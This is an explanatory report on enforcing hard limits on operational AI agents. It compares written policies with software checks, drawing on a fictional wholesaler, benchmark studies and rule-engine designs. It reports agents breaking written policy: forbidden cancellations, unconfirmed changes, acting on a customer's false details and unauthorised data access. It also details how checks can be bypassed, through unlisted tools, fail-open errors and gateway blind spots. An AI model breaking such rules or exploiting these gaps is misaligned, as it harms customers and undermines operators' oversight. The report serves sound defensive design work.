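# Hard limits on what operational AI agents may do

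## Operational agents and the limits placed on them

An operational agent is an AI system that carries out work in live business or IT systems by calling tools. It may investigate a failed server, give a new employee access to an application or refund a customer, using the same ticketing, cloud and finance systems as staff. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses each step based on the situation. Organisations that run such agents often forbid a few actions outright. For example, an agent may be allowed to restart a test server at any hour but never to pay a supplier at midnight.

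A company can express such a prohibition in two ways. A policy statement is a rule in ordinary language that people or a model are expected to follow, but nothing enforces it. A hard limit is a rule enforced by software outside the model, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the model decides. "Never close a critical incident" is a policy statement while it appears only in the agent's instructions, and it becomes a hard limit once the ticketing system rejects the closure. Atlassian's guide *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira* argues for hard limits because an agent can forget or misread its instructions. Atlassian sells Jira, the work-tracking product that enforces these limits, so its guide is weak evidence, and experiments are needed to measure how often agents break written instructions.

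### From an alert to an updated record

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, demonstrates its DevOps Agent with the example of a link-shortening website that starts returning errors. The product is for teams that keep software services running. The agent's work begins with an alert, a warning that a measurement has crossed a threshold or that something has failed. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent first compares the new alert with ongoing investigations, typically over a 20-minute window, and either attaches it to one of them or opens a new one.

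In the demonstration, the agent then tested possible causes against logs and measurements. It found that the database was rejecting writes, and that a code change that wrote to it in batches had gone live 47 minutes before the rejections began. Within five minutes of the alarm, the agent had posted the cause, the code change responsible and two possible remedies (more flexible database capacity, or a return to the previous version) to the team's chat channel. When the alert arrives as a ticket, the agent also writes its findings and plan in the ticket.

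The model itself produces only text, so every look at a log and every posted message took a tool call: a structured request by the agent to do something in another system, with named arguments. A call to close a ticket might look like this:

`update_incident(number: "INC-2041", state: "closed", note: "Restored previous release")`

Ordinary software receives the model's one-line request, sends it to the ticketing system and returns the result to the model. Requests to read a log, close a ticket or pay an invoice all have the same format, so it is practical to check them in one place.

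In this case, AWS's agent only gave advice, but other agents act on their own diagnosis. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running) can restart applications, resize machines and grant access rights. In autonomous mode, it can also close incidents if the customer's settings permit it. ServiceNow, a large supplier of ticketing software, offers workflows that resolve and close incidents without a person, as described in its *Agentic AI in Incident Management*.

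AWS reports that its agent found the right root cause up to 94 per cent of the time for customers who tried it before general release. Even at that rate, about one diagnosis in seventeen is wrong. A wrong diagnosis wastes some of a person's time if they read it before anything is done, but it does much more harm if the agent has already restarted the wrong machine.

### The records that the agent changes

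Hard limits depend on the settled vocabulary of IT departments, because a rule can only refer to things that the records contain. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to an IT service or a drop in its quality. Staff resolve an incident when they repair the cause or put a workaround in place. Closed is the final status, after which nobody takes further action. Under Emory's definition, an incident is closed when the customer or user is satisfied, so a resolved incident may not yet be ready to close.

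Priority is how quickly someone should deal with an incident. It combines impact, which is the effect on the business, with urgency, which is how long a fix can wait before the effect becomes serious. For example, a fault in year-end accounting software may have a high impact but a low urgency in March. ServiceNow's *Define priority lookup rules* gives the sample table below, which the software uses to set the priority automatically.

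| | High urgency | Medium urgency | Low urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | 1 – Critical | 2 – High | 3 – Moderate |
| Medium impact | 2 – High | 3 – Moderate | 4 – Low |
| Low impact | 3 – Moderate | 4 – Low | 5 – Planning |

Only one of the nine combinations of impact and urgency yields the top priority class. A critical incident, which IT staff often write as P1, is a service failure or security event in that class. The priority field is read-only by default, but whoever sets the impact and urgency in effect sets the priority, which affects any rule that uses it.

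A change request is a formal proposal to alter something, such as returning a program to its previous version. The configuration database (CMDB) records an organisation's IT components and how they depend on one another, for instance which database the ordering website relies on and which server that database runs on. Both people and agents use it. One workflow in ServiceNow's *AI agents and agentic workflows in Simplified IT Service Management* attaches the affected component to each new incident, so an error in the CMDB can send the next investigation to the wrong machine.

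### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Vendors and researchers use the word "guardrail" both for filters on what a model says and for limits on what an agent does. Llama Guard, a well-known filter, sorts the messages going into and out of a chatbot by a fixed list of harms. According to *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), this approach treats safety as a property of text in isolation. That works badly for actions. In an example from *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard's classification of a command that erases every file on a machine depends on the surrounding text, although what matters is that nobody can undo the command.

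In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) place filters between the model and the user, and limits on action between the agent's proposal and the system that would carry it out. They regard the two as complementary, which seems right, since a content filter would not block the message "I have closed the incident" and a rule about closures would not block an insult in a reply to a customer.

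Product names do not reliably distinguish checks on content from limits on action. UiPath's *Guardrails*, from a maker of automation software, uses the term to cover checks on the agent's instructions, on traffic to and from the model, and on the inputs and outputs of tools. AWS has used "Guardrails" for checks on harmful content, leaked data and planted instructions, and "policy" for rules about which actions an agent may take. In June 2026 it connected the two, so that its policy check can also use the results of the content check (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A buyer who hears that a product "has guardrails" therefore knows very little about whether it will stop a midnight payment. Only a limit on action does that, and "hard limit" here always means a limit on action.

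### A company with four limits

Brackley Supply is a fictional wholesaler of catering equipment. It sells through a website, pays several hundred suppliers and runs one operational agent, which responds to IT alerts and handles routine payments and refunds. The company sets the agent four hard limits:

- The agent may not close a P1 incident. A premature closure would take people off a failure that is still hurting customers.
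- The agent may not make payments, refunds or credits outside 08:00 to 18:00 on working days. Money that leaves by mistake at night may be beyond recall before anyone in finance sees it.
- The agent may propose edits to the CMDB but not make them. A single false dependency could mislead every later diagnosis and change that relies on it.
- The agent needs a named person's approval for critical changes, which at Brackley means changes to the website, the payment service or the warehouse system. A bad change to one of these could stop the company trading before anyone had weighed the risk.

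Brackley checks each tool call at an enforcement point between the agent and the target system, where a rule can still stop the call. The check returns one of three verdicts: allow, ask a person, or deny. Each rule bases its verdict on facts, which are pieces of data such as an incident's priority or the time. The payment limit requires a clock and a calendar of public holidays. The limit on critical changes depends on which system a command will touch, which is often harder to establish.

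Two of the four limits refer an action to another party instead of simply blocking it. An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person accepts or refuses it, and Brackley uses one for critical changes. For the CMDB, it uses a proposal-only write, in which the agent submits a change and another party applies it.

Suppose card payments on the website begin to fail at 02:10 on a Saturday. Impact and urgency are both high, so the incident is a P1. The agent asks to read the logs, and the verdict is allow. It traces the fault to Friday evening's release and asks to restore the previous version of the payment service. The verdict is ask, so the approval gate alerts the named manager, who accepts at 02:25. Payments recover. The agent notices that the CMDB lists a retired server under the payment service and submits a correction, which a colleague will apply on Monday. It then tries to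 refund 38 customers whom the fault charged twice, and the verdict is deny. The verdict is also deny when it tries to close the incident, so the engineer on call checks the service and closes it.

### Where a verdict can be wrong

The 38 customers wait until Monday for their money. The delay is a real drawback, but the check worked as intended, since Brackley meant to stop all weekend refunds and accepted the delay. A false block is a legitimate action that a rule stops. For example, the check might block a refund at 10:00 on a Tuesday because its clock is in the wrong time zone. A missed violation is a forbidden action that a rule lets through, such as when the agent sends a refund at 22:00 using a tool for "goodwill adjustments" that nobody had listed in the rule.

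A fixed, automatic rule can still be wrong much of the time, both by blocking permitted actions and by missing violations. *ActPlane* (2026), which proposes a check inside the computer's operating system, compared that design with existing methods. One of these, matching tool calls against fixed text patterns, led to the right outcome in only 45.3 per cent of 190 runs. In the rest, it either blocked a compliant run or missed a violation. The test was a hard one, with permitted actions chosen to lie near the boundary or to resemble violations, so the figure does not estimate error rates in ordinary use.

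The verdict "ask" is hard to score. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts it as a false positive when the run was safe, because it interrupted someone unnecessarily. When the run was unsafe, the paper does not count it as a catch, because the outcome still depended on the person's answer. This scoring is strict, but an operator who counts only refusals will miss the burden of needless questions.

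Hard limits narrow what an agent can do, but it can still make harmful mistakes within them. If the agent refunds the wrong customer at 11:00 on a Tuesday, it breaks none of Brackley's four limits. Sohail and Haider saw the same problem in their trials of an agent in a business application. When they turned off their own safety layers, two changes to the wrong record passed every check in the application, because the user had permission and the request was well formed.

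Coverage is the share of routes to an action that pass through the enforcement point. Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives an example of incomplete coverage. In the mode where a person reviews the agent's actions, approval buttons appear for operations on cloud infrastructure, but the agent can send emails and chat messages without approval unless the customer adds further rules. If the check stops working, a system that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it.

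### Limits as ordinary settings

Operators can now set these limits without custom engineering. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes how an administrator can attach allow, ask and deny rules to individual tools of the Azure SRE Agent. GitLab, a software development platform, offers the same three options in a beta feature, which by default allows reading and asks before writing or deleting. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*. In March 2026, AWS made generally available an allow-or-deny check that runs outside the agent's code (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

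In Microsoft's product, however, an "ask" rule pauses for a person only in review mode. In autonomous mode the system approves the action itself, so Brackley's fourth limit would stop nothing if it were written as an "ask" rule for an agent in that mode. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes a service-desk agent that pauses at steps where it has low confidence, which can include irreversible ones such as closing a work item. The pause is useful, but it is not a hard limit if it depends on the agent's own confidence.

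The existence of a setting that limits an agent does not show that the limit works under demanding conditions. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry on ServiceNow, an outside review of public documents, records that customers can require approval and restrict an agent's access to data. It lists "None found" for internal and third-party safety evaluations.

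## Written instructions compared with enforced rules

A policy statement and a hard limit can forbid the same act, such as closing a P1 incident, but they work very differently.

| | Policy statement | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what reads it | Staff, and the model as part of its instructions | Software at the enforcement point |
| When it applies | When the model takes it into account in choosing a step | At every tool call that the rule covers |
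| What happens on a breach | The action goes ahead unless something else stops it | The action does not run, and the agent receives a refusal |
| What record remains | The changed data and the agent's own account of its work | A log entry with the call, the rule and the verdict |

Written instructions and enforced rules leave different records. If the agent closes a P1 incident against its written instructions, its summary will probably read like the summary of a correct run, and people will discover the breach only if they compare the ticket with the policy.

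When software enforces a rule, it logs each refusal, so an operator can see which instruction the agent neglects most. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that turns a written policy into rules for tool calls. Each rule keeps the policy sentence it came from, and the agent receives that sentence with every refusal. In the paper's tests on simulated airline bookings, the software logged 226 refusals, 61 per cent of them for changes the customer had not confirmed.

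### From a sentence to a rule

The airline's policy in those tests contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". A new clerk could follow it on the first day. Software needs more, and the rule that Yu and colleagues' system produced amounts to this:

```
forbid:  update_reservation_flights
when:    the reservation's cabin is basic economy
reason:  "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
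```

Each line of the rule specifies something the sentence left open. "Modified" could include a change of passengers or baggage, but the rule covers only the tool that changes flights. The cabin comes from the reservation record, so a customer's claim to hold a better ticket has no effect. Someone must also decide what happens when the record is missing. A rule that blocks a call when a condition is true will allow the call if the record is missing, while a rule that allows a call only when a condition is true will block it. Even with these details specified, the rule was too broad because it also blocked cabin upgrades that another clause of the policy allows.

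Written instructions can leave open questions that a clerk would settle with common sense but that an enforced rule must settle in advance. For example, the airline's agent must describe a change and obtain a "yes" from the customer before making it, but this instruction doesn't specify whether one "yes" covers two changes announced together. Yu and colleagues required one confirmation per change, and accepted it only from the customer's own messages, never from the agent's claim that the customer had agreed. The rules they used to count violations leave out the duty to describe the change first, because software could not check it.

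Other written instructions depend on what happened earlier. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on sending a message outside the organisation if it contains sensitive data and untrusted material has influenced it. The tool call includes the recipient's address but no record of what influenced the message. The system described in the paper therefore records which documents and tool results fed into each message, and traces that chain back before letting the message go.

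### Silent failures in a simulated airline

The airline policy comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second model plays the customer. The agent reads a policy document and uses tools to change a database, and the benchmark scores each run largely on whether the database ends in the right state. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it, so the written policy is the only protection against a forbidden cancellation.

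For *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran all 50 airline tasks five times each with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Of the failures, 78 per cent were silent wrong states, in which the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

The runs were then repeated with four fixed checks between the agent and the database. The checks refused cancellations the fare rules did not allow, baggage changes that broke the allowance rules, any change in the number of passengers, and changes to a record the agent had not yet read. A refused call left the database unchanged and returned a reason to the agent, which could try something else. If a check itself failed to run, the call was allowed through.

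| Runs | Successful with written policy only | Successful with four checks added |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all 50 tasks | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, the 26 tasks where a check fired | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, the 24 tasks where none fired | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) |
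| gpt-5.2, all 50 tasks | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) |

The first gain, of 12.4 percentage points, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2, and the repeat with new seeds gave almost the same result. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26 per cent of the tasks in all five attempts with the checks, compared with 8 per cent without them. Consistency matters in live use because the agent usually gets one attempt, and a silent failure doesn't prompt anyone to try again.

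A mechanism that can only refuse actions can make an agent more successful because of how the tasks are scored. A forbidden cancellation spoils the final database, and the agent carries on unaware. If the cancellation is refused, the database is unharmed and the agent learns that its plan was wrong. Consistent with this explanation, 25 of the 31 additional successes were on tasks where a check fired. The small rise on the other tasks could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation check.

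In one task, the customer gives false details to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. Better wording in the instructions would probably not have helped, because the model had the correct rule but was relying on the customer's false details. Agents still have to find a correct action after a check blocks a wrong one, and in another task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

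Reddy and colleagues also tried eight tasks from the benchmark's online shop, whose tools already enforce many of their own rules. For instance, its cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending, so the extra checks mostly duplicated existing ones. With the extra checks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 of 64. The difference could be chance, and the researchers attribute it largely to a coding error in one check. If Brackley's ticketing system already rejects attempts to close P1 incidents, enforcing the same rule elsewhere will add little.

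The result for gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, is less certain because the confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody repeated the test. Still, the checks blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. Some of those calls may have been blocked by mistake, but the model still seems to have proposed changes that the policy forbade.

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. They also did not separate the effect of the refusal from that of the reason returned with it, which is itself a written instruction that arrives just when the agent needs it. The study therefore shows that checks with explanations improved on this policy document alone, but the best possible prompt might have narrowed the gap.

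### Fewer violations and fewer changes

Yu and colleagues counted violations directly, because task success measures obedience only indirectly. Their agent ran on a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own machines. It attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of 114 shop tasks four times. They counted violations against a separate set of hand-written rules, because a count based on the enforced rules would inevitably have looked good.

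| | Written policy only | With enforced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes made | 353 | 116 |
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Shop: changes made | 611 | 582 |
| Shop: changes that broke the policy | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |

The large improvement in the airline result may partly reflect the agent making only a third as many changes, since an agent that made none would have a perfect record. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent became no less useful, because its success rate rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent. That rise could be due to chance, although the gain in tasks that the agent solved repeatedly was clearer.

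Their results for a second model suggest caution. With the rules in force, Llama 3.3 70B made 28 changes in 250 airline runs but succeeded in 117, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change to the database. The right action in many of the airline tasks seems to be to leave the booking alone, which favours any mechanism that refuses changes. An IT department would not get the same benefit, because its agent usually has to repair something.

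The shop is the better test of whether rules reduce violations without reducing work, because the agent made almost as many changes there with enforced rules as without them. Violations still fell from 188 to 40. This is compatible with Reddy and colleagues' finding that checks add little in the shop. A shop's tool can verify that an order is pending but not that the customer agreed to cancel it, and missing confirmations accounted for 84 per cent of the refusals in the shop. Missing confirmations rarely spoil the final database, which would explain why the agent broke the policy less often but did not succeed more often. It succeeded in 52.4 per cent of runs without enforced rules and 50.2 per cent with them, a difference within the range of chance. Of the 239 successful shop runs without enforced rules, 52 contained at least one violation, which an operator who checked only whether tasks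 were completed would have missed.

The counts also depend on the unanswered question about confirmations. If one "yes" covers every change the agent has just announced, the share of violating changes before enforcement drops to 36.8 per cent in the airline and 13.6 per cent in the shop. Enforcement still cuts these to 2.6 and 5.3 per cent, so it reduces violations under either reading, though by different amounts. Of the 40 violations left in the shop, 21 broke two clauses that were in the written policy but that no enforced rule covered.

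### Selected tasks and stronger models

Palumbo and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons so far of written instructions and enforced rules, using stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro). Their system, which they first called PCAS and later FORGE, enforces policies that a person or a model has translated into a formal language. On six selected tau2-bench tasks, agents given the written policy succeeded in 52 of 90 trials. Agents under enforcement succeeded in 88 of 90, although they had no written policy and learned the rules only from refusals.

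However, the researchers had picked the six tasks to represent different kinds of violation. In a later evaluation they used all 50 airline and 114 shop tasks, gave every agent the written policy, and replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent in the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent in the shop. Reddy and colleagues also found a larger gain on selected tasks, with 30 points on eight tasks rich in forbidden actions and 12.4 points on the full set. The selected tasks indicate how much a limit can help when an agent is about to break a rule, but the full sets are a better guide to its effect on an ordinary workload.

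Palumbo and colleagues also provide a rare result from outside customer service, using a system of several agents that investigates the side effects of medicines. With written instructions, the agents accessed data from the FDA, the American medicines regulator, without authorisation 40 times in 15 trials. With enforced rules they never did so, and their answers were just as accurate.

All these models had successors by the autumn of 2026, and there is little evidence on the newest ones. *Think Before You Act* (2026) includes Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. In the benchmark's telecoms tasks, where the agent helps customers to repair their phone service, a check before certain actions raised the share of tasks that the model solved in all three attempts from 74.6 to 82.5 per cent. This is encouraging for checks in general, but this check is not a hard limit, because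 it relies partly on another model's judgement and lets the next proposal through unchecked once the agent has used up its permitted revisions (at most two). Also, the most common failure in these tasks is giving up too early rather than taking a forbidden action.

The same paper's airline results are more relevant, though they do not include Opus 5.5. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four models and fell for two. With Claude Opus 4.6, the check sent back only 0.08 proposals per run, or about one proposal in every twelve runs. Strong models may seldom propose a forbidden change. If so, enforced rules would do less for their average success and would mainly help in the rare run where the model does propose one.

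Customer service tests are an imperfect guide to how often an operational agent would break its instructions, because simulated customers plead, mislead and change their minds. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark on which to repeat their study but found none suitable. The nearest, a simulated workplace called WorkBench, sets cooperative tasks, and only one of the five checks tried there ever fired. Brackley's agent deals mainly with logs and tickets, so it may break its instructions much less often than an airline's agent. The limits would still be useful if the rate were low, since a single wrong payment or a prematurely closed P1 incident can do more harm than many failed chats.

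### What written policy does better

A hard limit covers only the cases its author thought of, so Brackley's check on refunds could miss the tool for "goodwill adjustments". A model given the written instruction "no money leaves the company at night" may well recognise that a goodwill adjustment is a payment and wait until morning. It needs no list of tools, and it can apply the instruction to a tool that Brackley installs next year. Palumbo and colleagues concede that if a formal policy omits a condition, the software enforcing it cannot recover what the policy's author meant.

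Much of a policy is also hard to translate into rules that software can enforce. Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to rules that software can decide from the proposed call and the current data, which excludes questions of legal interpretation and human judgement. Yu and colleagues' software extracted candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of the shop's. "Tell the customer clearly why the service failed" is a sensible instruction for Brackley's agent, but no database field shows whether the agent complied.

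Instructions can also tell an agent what to do, which a refusal does poorly. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that combines instructions with enforced rules. It adds procedures and warnings to what the model reads, and separately blocks some requests and holds risky tool calls for approval. On 26 back-office tasks, five such policies together raised the success rate of an open-weight OpenAI model from 46.2 to 78.2 per cent. Some of the improvement came from blocking questions that the agent had no means of answering. But a written warning steered the agent away from unreliable data sources. The agent also had a habit of taking wrong totals from summary pages, and a written procedure led it to the right ones, which a list of forbidden actions would not have done.

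People who build hard limits usually reply that limits and written instructions serve different purposes. Written instructions guide every choice the agent makes, but the agent sometimes makes mistakes. A limit prevents those mistakes for a few actions, provided that the check receives the right facts and covers every route. An instruction about style is enough for Brackley's ticket notes, because the company can accept a clumsy one now and then. A limit on midnight payments is justified because even an occasional one is unacceptable and the condition is easy to check.

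This reply seems right, and it implies that a company should keep the written instruction after adding the enforced rule, as most of the experiments did. An agent that has read about Brackley's payment hours can tell the 38 customers to expect their refunds on Monday, and if it tries to pay them on Saturday anyway, the check will block the payments.

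## How an action is checked before it runs

When Brackley's agent requests a refund on a Saturday, software completes five steps before anything reaches the payment system. It intercepts the tool call, fetches the facts the rules depend on, evaluates the rules, returns a verdict with a reason, and logs the result.

An enforcement point is a reference monitor for tool calls. James Anderson's 1972 *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor as a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that no program can bypass it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Most of the design choices below affect how well an enforcement point meets these conditions.

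### From tool call to verdict

Interception is easy because ordinary software already passes on the model's requests. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a system that holds each call at this point and puts it into a standard form, with an identifier, a tool name and arguments. A malformed call goes back to the agent as an error. For the rest, the system applies a decision function, which in this report's terms is:

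`D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny`

The agent's request supplies the tool and the arguments. The state is the other information that bears on the decision, such as an incident's priority, the time, or the calls the agent has already made. The policy is the set of rules in force. If the rules are fixed, the same four inputs always give the same verdict, so an engineer can rerun a disputed call and find out why the check blocked it.

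Suppose the agent tries to close a P1 incident with the call `update_incident(number: "INC-2041", state: "closed", note: "Restored previous release")`. Brackley's check might work like this:

```
check(call):
    if call.tool is "update_incident" and call.state is "closed":
        incident = ticketing_system.read(call.number)
        if the read failed:
            return deny, "Priority unknown"
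        if incident.priority is 1:
            return deny, "The agent may not close a P1 incident"
    return the verdict of the remaining rules

verdict, reason = check(call)
log(time, call, facts, verdict, reason)

allow: send the call to the ticketing system
ask:   hold the call until a person answers
deny:  return the reason to the agent
```

The ticketing system returns a priority of 1, so the check denies the action and the incident stays open. The agent's note about the restored release doesn't affect the result, however convincing it is.

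Jin and colleagues' system logs the verdict before it runs the call, then logs the start and the end of the action. If the log shows a start but no end, an engineer knows to check whether the change went through. Brackley's version also logs the facts behind the verdict, so that the refusal wouldn't look like a mistake if someone lowered the incident to P2 ten minutes later. Jin and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements of its performance.

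*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) organises its rules in much the same way. Each rule has a trigger, which is the kind of event that makes the software check the rule, and conditions that determine whether the software should step in.

### Where the facts come from

The check reads the priority from the ticketing system instead of requiring the agent to state it in its call. The agent would usually state it correctly, but the limit exists for the times when the agent is wrong. An agent that has mistaken a P1 for a minor fault will also report a low priority, and the check would then repeat the mistake. Facts should therefore come from the system of record, which holds the official version of the data.

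In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, for example, a customer can confirm whether they agreed to a change, but only the booking record can show which fare they bought. The agent's own claims can't establish either fact.

A fixed rule can still depend on the agent's own opinion, as Atlassian's pauses at low-confidence steps do. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if "confidence" is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number as an argument of its own call.

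*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides facts by how the software obtains them. It computes some directly from structured data, such as whether an earlier step still requires the user's approval. Others are not in any database field, so a language model reads text and picks from a fixed list of answers, for instance on whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The remaining facts combine these two kinds with "and", "or" and "not". The verdict follows mechanically from the facts, but a wrong answer from the model can produce a wrong verdict. Operators should prefer directly computed facts for hard limits where they can get them, and these facts are enough to check a P1 closure or a midnight payment.

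### When rules disagree

Brackley's agent may close incidents but may not close P1 incidents, so an attempt to close INC-2041, a P1 incident, matches two rules with opposite effects. The operator has to decide beforehand which rule takes precedence.

Jin and colleagues' system checks each tool call against its built-in prohibitions, then any restrictions for the current run, then the operator's own rules, and then the defaults for the agent's current mode. It applies the first operator rule that matches, so a broad permission placed above a narrow prohibition would override it. If nothing matches, the call runs unless someone has marked the tool as needing confirmation, so Brackley's unlisted tool for "goodwill adjustments" could still pay out money.

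Cedar, a language that AWS developed for writing access rules, avoids both problems. Each request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and a context (other details of the request). Brackley's two rules could look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"operations",
        action == Action::"closeIncident",
        resource);

forbid (principal == Agent::"operations",
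        action == Action::"closeIncident",
        resource)
when { resource.priority == 1 };
```

Cedar evaluates every rule and combines the results in three steps:

1. If any prohibition applies, the answer is Deny.
2. If none applies but a permission does, the answer is Allow.
3. If no rule applies, the answer is Deny.

The agent can therefore close a P3 incident but not a P1, and it cannot delete any incident, because no rule permits deletion. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove this, and also to prove that actions are denied by default and that prohibitions override permissions. These properties let anyone understand a prohibition without reading the permissions, including any added later.

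Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denial by default in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that if someone forgets a permission, the system refuses legitimate work and people soon complain, but if someone forgets a prohibition, the system allows the wrong action and perhaps nobody notices. Operational agents don't complain, so a forgotten permission may take longer to discover, but the refusals will appear in the log.

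Cedar's answer is always Allow or Deny, so an approval gate needs additional logic. The answer includes the names of the rules that decided it, so an application could treat a refusal by the rule on critical changes as a signal to alert a manager, then resubmit the request with the manager's approval in the context. According to Cedar's introductory guide, the application is responsible for performing the operation or returning an error, so a program that ignored a Deny would have no hard limit.

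A fixed order of precedence settles every conflict, but it doesn't tell the author that the result is not what they meant. Zhang and colleagues look for such mistakes before deployment. Their facts can take only a limited number of fixed values, so a solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy logical conditions, can cover every combination. It looks for a set of facts *r* and a verdict *v* such that:

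`the policy gives v for r, and v breaks a stated safety condition`

A solution might be a P1 closure that the rules would allow. If there is no solution, the rules satisfy the condition for every combination of facts. This guarantee does not cover a safety condition that nobody wrote down or a fact that the language model got wrong.

### When the check itself breaks

A check may fail because the ticketing system doesn't respond in time, a rule contains a bug, or the checking service is down. The operator then has to choose whether to let the action run (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

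In the airline tests, Reddy and colleagues' checks failed open, meaning that they let an action through when the check itself failed, because the researchers did not want faults in the checks to cause new false blocks. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a hard limit that failed open would hold only while the checking code worked. The problem is worse during an outage, because the fault that causes a P1 incident may also slow down the systems that supply the facts the check needs. If Brackley's check timed out while reading the priority and failed open, the agent's closure could go through.

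Cedar denies requests by default, but a Cedar prohibition can fail open because Cedar skips any rule that produces an error when evaluated. Suppose INC-2041 has no priority field. Cedar cannot compare a missing field with 1, so it skips the prohibition. The permission still applies, so Cedar returns Allow. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that hit an error, but decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules might refuse every request after someone added a faulty 101st.

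One way to close this gap is to check rules against a schema, a formal description of the data, before using them, as Cedar's security guidance recommends. The application can also refuse any action for which Cedar returns an error with its answer. Alternatively, Brackley could move the condition into the permission, so that the agent may close an incident only when its priority is 2, 3, 4 or 5. Cedar would then deny the closure of an incident with no priority, unless a broader rule permitted it.

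Failing closed can block actions that are urgently needed. If Brackley's check broke at 02:10, the agent could not restore the payment service, and customers would be unable to pay until an engineer restored it by hand. Not every action has to fail closed. Brackley could let the agent keep reading most logs while the check is down, but refuse closures, payments and changes. It would also need an alarm for when the check breaks, because a blocked agent may appear to have nothing to do.

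### Four places to put the check

Brackley can enforce a rule in the agent's software, at a gateway (a shared service that agents' tool calls pass through), in the target system, or through the credentials it issues to the agent.

| Place | What it can take into account | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The conversation, the task, earlier calls and the proposed arguments | Actions by other agents and scripts, and the effects of a general-purpose command |
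| Gateway | The caller's identity, the tool and the arguments, for every agent connected to it | Direct connections to the target system, and the state of a record unless something looks it up |
| Target system's permissions | The current record at the moment of the change, whichever route the request took | The conversation, events in other systems, and the difference between a person and an agent that share an account |
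| Credentials issued | Which systems and operations the agent may use at all | Usually the details of a request, such as the amount of a payment |

The agent's own software has the most context and is often the easiest place to start checking actions. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect their check to an agent mainly through three function calls: one when a task arrives, one before each tool call and one after each result. But a faulty update to the agent's software could remove the check. General-purpose tools are also hard to check, because a tool that runs any program can have almost any effect, and its name doesn't indicate which. For one of their benchmarks, Tiffany and colleagues withdrew a tool for running Python code from every agent, and required their own policies to specify which terminal commands an agent could use.

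A gateway applies the same rules to many agents and keeps the check outside all of them. AWS's AgentCore does this with rules written in Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The rule printed below that requirement permits only amounts under 500, so it would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500.

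The limited information available at the gateway is a more serious constraint. In AgentCore, a rule's result depends on the caller, the tool, the gateway, the call's arguments and labels attached to the caller's login. Brackley's `update_incident` call contains the incident's number but not its priority. To block P1 closures at the gateway, the company would need another component to look up the priority and add it to the request. If the agent supplied the priority instead, the check would again rely on the agent to report it correctly.

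The target system holds the record, so it can check and change the record in a single step. A gateway might read an incident's priority as 2 and pass on the request to close it just before a colleague raises it to P1. The ticketing system can prevent this by checking the priority as it closes the incident. It can also apply the rule to requests from old scripts and from agents that nobody connected to the gateway. However, Brackley would have to maintain separate rules in its ticketing, payment and warehouse systems, each of which supports only certain kinds of rule.

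Credentials are the least precise of the four. They follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined in 1975 as giving every program and user only the rights that the job requires. If the agent's CMDB account can submit proposals but cannot edit records, a mistake in the gateway's rules will not let an edit through. But a credential that allows refunds normally allows them at any hour, unless the company issues one that expires at 18:00.

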